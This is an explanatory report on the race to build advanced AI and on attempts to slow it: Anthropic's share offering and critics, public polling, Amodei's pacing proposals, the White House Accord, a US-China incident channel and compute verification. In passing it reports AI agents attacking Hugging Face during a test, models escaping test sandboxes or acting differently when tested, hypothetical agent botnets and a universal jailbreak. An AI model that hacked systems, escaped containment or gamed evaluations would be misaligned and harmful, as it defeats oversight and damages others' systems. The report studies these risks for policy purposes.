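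The signatories include Soares, who wants a worldwide ban, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic shouldn't have so much power without agreeing that AI is likely to kill anyone. So the list, which had passed 1,000 names by 24 November, is evidence of distrust in one company and doesn't measure belief in extinction. Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

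The statement didn't stop Anthropic's share offering, the largest ever, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The statement did show how far the company had fallen out with people who had once supported it, a split that Nolan (2026) also describes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Singling out the company that talks most about extinction carries a risk, because its rivals are racing too and could conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

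### Is extinction talk good for business?

Many critics suspect that AI companies profit from frightening people. Saying that a product could destroy the world implies that it is very powerful, which appeals to investors. In the Byline Times article *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) argues that AI firms use unproven warnings to justify restricting smaller rivals while they seek more influence over regulation.

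Karpf makes a more careful version of this argument. He believes that Amodei's fear is genuine but secondary to his ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that the outside evaluators Amodei proposes placing inside every lab would stay independent. Karpf argues that evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff around them would soon apply for jobs at the lab, and that if they were paid as much as the staff, the money would come from people invested in Anthropic.

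Coxon had expected the suspicion and wrote that his post was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Yudkowsky and Soares sell books, but they want to abolish the AI they are supposedly advertising.

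The marketing theory therefore doesn't generally explain why people fear extinction, but it better explains how companies use that fear. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures, and also presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI. The warning protects the company if shareholders later sue, and the claim about the offering helps to sell shares.

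Only some rules protect incumbents. Expensive licences for every developer would hurt small companies most. California's SB 1047, which applied only to the largest models, would have mostly burdened the leading companies. If a judge granted the nonprofits' request, the five defendants would have to stop, and their smaller competitors could catch up.

### Warning of extinction while building the technology

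In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone but still goes to work the next day seems to contradict himself.

Some people conclude that the warnings must be insincere, because nobody who believed them would carry on with the work. The nonprofits accept the warnings in their complaint and conclude that the work has to stop. A critic can't consistently use both arguments, because the complaint is much weaker if the executives didn't mean what they said.

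Hubinger's position can be consistent, because someone who fears extinction has a reason to work at a careful lab if that lab makes the outcome safer by taking part in the race. The Next Web describes a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but expects that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least.

That defence depends on how much the careful lab speeds up the race by joining it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the other labs' systems would have a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careful lab's would have a 15 per cent chance. If the careful lab joins and comes first a third of the time, the overall risk falls to 21.7 per cent. But if its presence speeds up the race and adds 5 percentage points to the risk from every system, the overall risk is 26.7 per cent, higher than if it had stayed out. In this example, joining reduces the risk only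 if it adds less than about 3.3 points.

Nobody has measured the real figure. In Gan's model, adding a third lab to a two-lab race raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent, far more than 3.3 points. However, the 75 per cent is an assumption, and the model's labs are all equally careful. Anthropic's defenders would have to show that its influence on other companies' safety makes up for the added pressure. The evidence for that influence, described earlier, is mixed.

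The same calculation more easily justifies an individual's decision to stay. One researcher barely changes the pace of a large company, so Hubinger may well do more good by working on alignment than by leaving. Coxon had a weaker reason to stay because he trained models rather than making them safe.

### Present harms, guesswork and slow organisations

Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. Several AI ethicists said this about the 2023 pause letter. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute similarly argues that Anthropic's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary errors and misuse. Criminals have used Anthropic's Claude models to commit fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government.

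Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, but the experiments didn't test Khlaaf's criticism, which is about how a company spends its limited time and staff.

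Another objection to Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is that nobody can measure such a probability. The Next Web points out that a personal estimate of an unprecedented event is not a measurement, and that some serious researchers put the risk close to zero. Axios takes the warnings seriously but still calls them "impossible to validate or appraise".

The danger of extinction could still be large even if the estimates of it are doubtful. People buy fire insurance without knowing the exact chance of a fire, and even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable in almost any other industry. But the same reasoning could be applied to any made-up number, so the estimates still need evidence, such as tests and incidents. The argument for racing relies on guesses too, because nobody has measured the chance that superintelligence would give its owner lasting military dominance.

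Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan dispute the story's pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. A hospital must retrain staff and rewrite procedures before a better model makes much difference to its patients. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, and they recommend making society more resilient.

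Their argument is strong for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes in employment. It is weaker for an AI that escapes from its developer. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. The argument also weakens the case for racing, because a country that is a few months ahead gains little if its factories and armed forces take years to use what its labs invent.

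### What the public thinks

Americans say they are worried and want caution, though the figures depend on the question. The polling company YouGov asked about extinction soon after the pause letter. Gallup and the Future of Life Institute asked about safety and speed in 2025. In a December 2025 experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI.

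| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 American adults | How concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Whether to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or to develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
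| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Whether and when developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | 14,239 adults in seven countries | Which of two proposals they preferred | Proposals for safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation |

The 64 per cent figure is the least surprising, because few people would ask for superhuman AI before anyone had shown it to be safe. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for the ban that its poll seems to support. Gallup's question mentions data security, so some of the 80 per cent may have been thinking about hackers. The YouGov figure includes people who are "somewhat concerned" about extinction, many of whom may rarely think about it. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans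 in the same month which of several threats was most likely to cause extinction, far more chose nuclear war than AI.

Most people polled about the 2023 pause supported it, but the majority was much smaller when the question was worded more neutrally. YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support across several versions of its question, while Rethink Priorities found 51 per cent among 2,444 people with a more neutral version.

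Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment was less prone to bias from loaded questions, because participants read a balanced account of risks and benefits and then compared whole proposals. Participants preferred safety in every country, though in China the result narrowly missed statistical significance. People with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs cared less about safety than others, which may be one reason governments are less cautious than their voters. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two countries that any treaty to end the race would need most: China, where people preferred national rules, and the United States, where they had no clear preference.

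None of these questions made respondents weigh safety against the risk of losing to a rival. In the same survey, Gallup found that roughly four in five Americans thought it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Many people evidently want both safety rules and a lead, and politicians can quote whichever answer is more useful to them. All these surveys predate Coxon's post.

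Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, suggest why it is hard to hold a mixed view in public. They interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023 and analysed millions of news articles and social media posts. They found three main debates, including whether to slow AI down or speed it up, and warn that nuance is difficult to promote when people fall back on familiar frames. Hubinger, who fears extinction and still works at a frontier developer, doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate over speed.

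Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came closest to testing how describing AI development as a race affects people's views, in a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Everyone in the experiment read that an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read an argument for staying ahead, others a warning that the race could cause catastrophic accidents, and others an appeal to common humanity. Those who read the warning supported cooperating with China more than investing further in military AI. But because every version mentioned an arms race, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the word "race". It also took place four years before ChatGPT was released.

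Nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly compares race, extinction and neutral wordings. Researchers could easily run one by randomly assigning people to four groups and describing the same proposed slowdown to each. They would tell the first group that China might win the race, the second that AI might kill everyone, the third both and the fourth neither. The third group would be the most informative, because voters in an election would hear both warnings.

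## What has been tried to slow the race, and has it worked?

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked the whole AI industry to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it.

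The employees were asking for the option to slow down later. They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge is useful in a stag hunt, where each lab holds back only if it expects the others to. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

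### Amodei's three steps

Amodei said he wrote his September essay because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training models. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

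His first step is for every frontier developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, as some banks do with their regulators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company can remove confidential material, but the evaluators can say publicly when a removal mattered. Evaluators with that much access could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, which is hard to do from outside.

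The second step is regulation that covers every American frontier developer, so that none falls behind the others by being careful. Amodei favours checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, a model that can break out of the sealed environment in which developers usually test it would need certified alignment properties before release.

The third step is an agreement with China. Parekh reports that Amodei considers four versions of it:

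- A ban on using AI for biological weapons, which he thinks feasible.
- Testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce.
- A speed limit on AI that builds better AI, modelled on the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, which he thinks only just possible.
- A full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Musk's full reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

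An endorsement commits a company to little until somebody sets a date and an amount, and all these executives had reason to welcome a slowdown that also applied to their rivals. OpenAI's behaviour afterwards was mixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that on 29 September the company unveiled products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, while Altman said it would delay selling shares until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

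### Six weeks that may delay AI by three days

*AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) lists the larger steps Anthropic took on 30 November, when Amodei published his second essay on pacing. The company postponed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment first. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it at once. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following.

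Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He also points out that six weeks is a long time when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors will sell whenever a lab shows restraint.

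The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much time the measures would gain. Its median estimate, reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is probably this small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can use what its staff learn in the meantime.

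The 14-day wait has a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it for every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how much such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines its figures with Lifland's.

| Wait before a new model can help with capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
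|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Gould and Bostock explain that waiting gains so little time because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the newest model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the previous model makes it 1.8 times as fast. A lab that has to use the older model for 14 days still does 90 per cent of the research it would have done with the newest, so it loses only 1.4 days. The loss recurs with every new model, and slower research also delays the next model, so short waits can add up to a month or more.

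Even the 60-day wait would gain only about four months, far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. All these estimates have wide margins of error because they depend on how quickly AI will improve once it does most of the research.

Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. That seems fair as a judgment of how much time was gained. But moving more than 100 people to safety work may reduce the risk even if dangerous AI arrives on the same day, and the table can't show that. Lifland also sees value in a company practising a technique it might later have to use for longer.

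### From one company's experiment to a law

Amodei doesn't expect voluntary steps to be enough. In the second essay, he outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks whenever it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
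- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
- **Pacing.** Once models reached certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

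The rules on training and internal use would close a serious gap. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for attacking Hugging Face, so a law that covered only released models would not have applied to it.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also quotes him as saying that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability by itself would only weakly deter companies from risking human extinction, because nobody would survive to sue them.

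The proposal's prospects depend on Congress and President Trump. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. But Trump has resisted new safety rules, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

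1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the industry should police itself. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the text says laws might eventually make sense. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

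The accord could make models safer by helping companies catch problems they would otherwise miss. But it doesn't limit how fast anyone can go, and in Gan's model it leaves the pace of the race unchanged. Its effect on safety also depends heavily on who picks the auditor, because a company that chooses and pays its own has an incentive to find a lenient one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had earlier proposed legislation to prevent such "evaluator shopping" by having someone rate evaluators and assign them to companies.

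The US government can also compel labs to act. Parekh recounts that in June it forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market for 20 days, then restricted OpenAI's too. The withdrawal followed a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which outside experts said would work on every frontier model. The government acted quickly and with legal force, but perhaps against the wrong target. It also stopped sales but not training, so a lab could still use its newest model to build the next one.

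### A hotline without a definition

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News, both governments confirmed the channel, and analysts thought such working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

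A channel like this could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid without being told to, Chinese officials might assume that the US government had ordered an attack. A quick call could correct that mistake, even if neither side had slowed its AI development.

The Trump administration has made clear that it wants to go no further. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*).

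It is also unclear how active the dialogue has been. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced on 26 September that the next round would take place in November. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Bessent as saying the two countries had "begun that important work" and were setting up the channel. Bessent also planned to discuss superintelligence with Chinese officials at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the promised exchange had taken place, though they may have met privately.

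The next table compares these efforts with the law that Amodei wants.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action in June | Anthropic, by law | Sales of its best models, for 20 days | US government |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their word | Nothing about speed | Company staff, outside auditors and boards |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Two governments, by their word | Nothing about speed | Nobody |
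| Anthropic's steps in November | Anthropic, as an experiment | One training run, some releases and early research use of new models | Embedded evaluators could |
| Amodei's proposed law | Every frontier developer in the United States | Early research use of new models, and training or deployment of unsafe ones | Agencies, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators |

Only one measure in force directly slows capability research, and it applies to a single company, which can drop it at any time. None of the measures that bind several companies or both countries slows them down.

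### What would a binding limit need?

A rule to slow AI development has to limit something inspectors can measure. The easiest option is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Suppose a treaty set a limit of 10²⁶ calculations per model. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days. A secret site with 5,000 such chips would need about 19 months. Inspectors who knew roughly how many chips had gone missing could estimate how long they had to find the chips.

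A fixed limit on computing power weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years the same limit would allow a model as capable as one trained with eight times as much computing power today. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's earlier proposal included yearly reviews of its computing-power thresholds and would eventually have replaced them with measures of capability. Amodei also thinks companies could more easily get round limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research. For instance, a company might record a research experiment as work for a customer.

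Limits on capability target the danger more directly but are harder to apply. Two experts can agree on how many chips a company used and still disagree about whether its model could help build a biological weapon. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but expects those decisions to involve disputed judgments. For now, he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is close to the common rule in Gan's model.

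Each kind of limit has weaknesses, so a sensible law might use both. A cap on research computing power would slow everyone down, and capability tests would catch a dangerous model built under the cap.

Inspectors also have to check compliance without learning secrets that a rival could use. Within one country, evaluators can sign confidentiality agreements, as in Anthropic's arrangement, but that isn't enough between rival countries. A developer could instead record its training run in segments and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each. A fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if anyone altered the record later, the record would no longer match its fingerprint. The inspectors would choose some segments at random, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat the calculations and report only whether the results match the record.

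Random checks can be very effective. If a developer falsified 10 per cent of its segments and inspectors checked 20 of them, they would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment. But this works only for computers the inspectors know about, so they would also need to count chips leaving the factories and look for undeclared data centres. SALT was easier to verify in this respect, because each side could use satellites to count the other's missile silos, but satellite images can't show what a chip is calculating.

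Finally, whoever breaks the rule must lose more than they gain. A government can fine a company, block its model or close its data centre. Nobody can do that to the United States or China, so each would have to deter the other by threatening to start racing again, cut off trade or, at worst, sabotage the other's project. Such threats work only if inspectors detect a violation before it produces a decisive lead, so the speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy.

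### Plan A and its fallback

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal for an international deal to slow AI down. Lifland explains when the group would pursue it and what it would do if it failed:

1. The United States pauses AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious.
2. It tries very hard to negotiate a deal with China. The aim is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely.
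3. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race whatever happens, the United States moves to Plan B. It resumes development as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

Lifland expects safety to require a slowdown of many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States can't get enough time by slowing down on its own. Amodei, by contrast, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Lifland thinks Amodei's essay implies that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small.

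In a stag hunt, where each side does best to cooperate if the other will, pausing first helps show that the United States is willing to cooperate. Chinese officials have reason to doubt American speeches about safety, but they would find it harder to dismiss a pause that cost American companies billions. The fallback limits what the United States could lose if China took advantage, and the threat of returning to it gives China a reason to keep the deal.

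The hardest part is the move from the second stage to the third. A Chinese government that meant to race would have good reason to prolong talks while it caught up, and the United States might struggle to distinguish this from months of hard bargaining by a government that wanted a deal. The plan would be safer if the United States decided in advance how long to wait and what evidence, such as inspections of large data centres, would persuade it to keep waiting.

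### Who would lose from a slowdown?

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to a slowdown companies arrange among themselves. If rivals agree to release better products more slowly, regulators may treat them as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and, according to Parekh, suggests an antitrust waiver. A law that imposed the same limit on each company would avoid the problem because the companies wouldn't need an agreement. A waiver would be quicker, but it should cover only safety, because executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could easily go on to discuss prices.

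Slower competition might also help the leading companies keep their lead. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself partly for this reason. A law limited to frontier developers would partly avoid this problem, because smaller companies could keep growing until they reached the frontier, and a waiting period could help them catch up. But the cost of evaluators and audits would hinder a newcomer just as it became a serious rival.

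Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argues that a race to the top works best when the most careful company leads, because it can then pull the others along. He has new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But he admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that a company can still encourage good practice from second place. Mowshowitz concludes that speeding up the field in exchange for influence over other companies is a bad trade if even the best company's standards are far too low.

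A slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so even a short delay could lead to many deaths. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths, or 0.125 per cent of 8 billion people. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. But if the extra year did nothing for safety, those people would die for no benefit, so a slowdown needs a plan for using the time. Hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models during the delay, which would reduce the loss.

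The most difficult objection is that rivals who don't sign could catch up. Amodei says that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay AI that can do most office work by 3.5 to 5 months. If China kept its pace, a waiting period that applied only in America would use up about 30 to 80 per cent of the lead. The delay of a year or two that Amodei wanted in September would use up all of it.

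Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and by stopping smuggling, distillation and the theft of models. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down when American companies did, and the United States would lose less of its lead than one would expect from the figures. But tighter controls also make China less likely to trust an American offer to slow down together. A few months of slower progress may be possible without China, but a slowdown lasting years would need its agreement.
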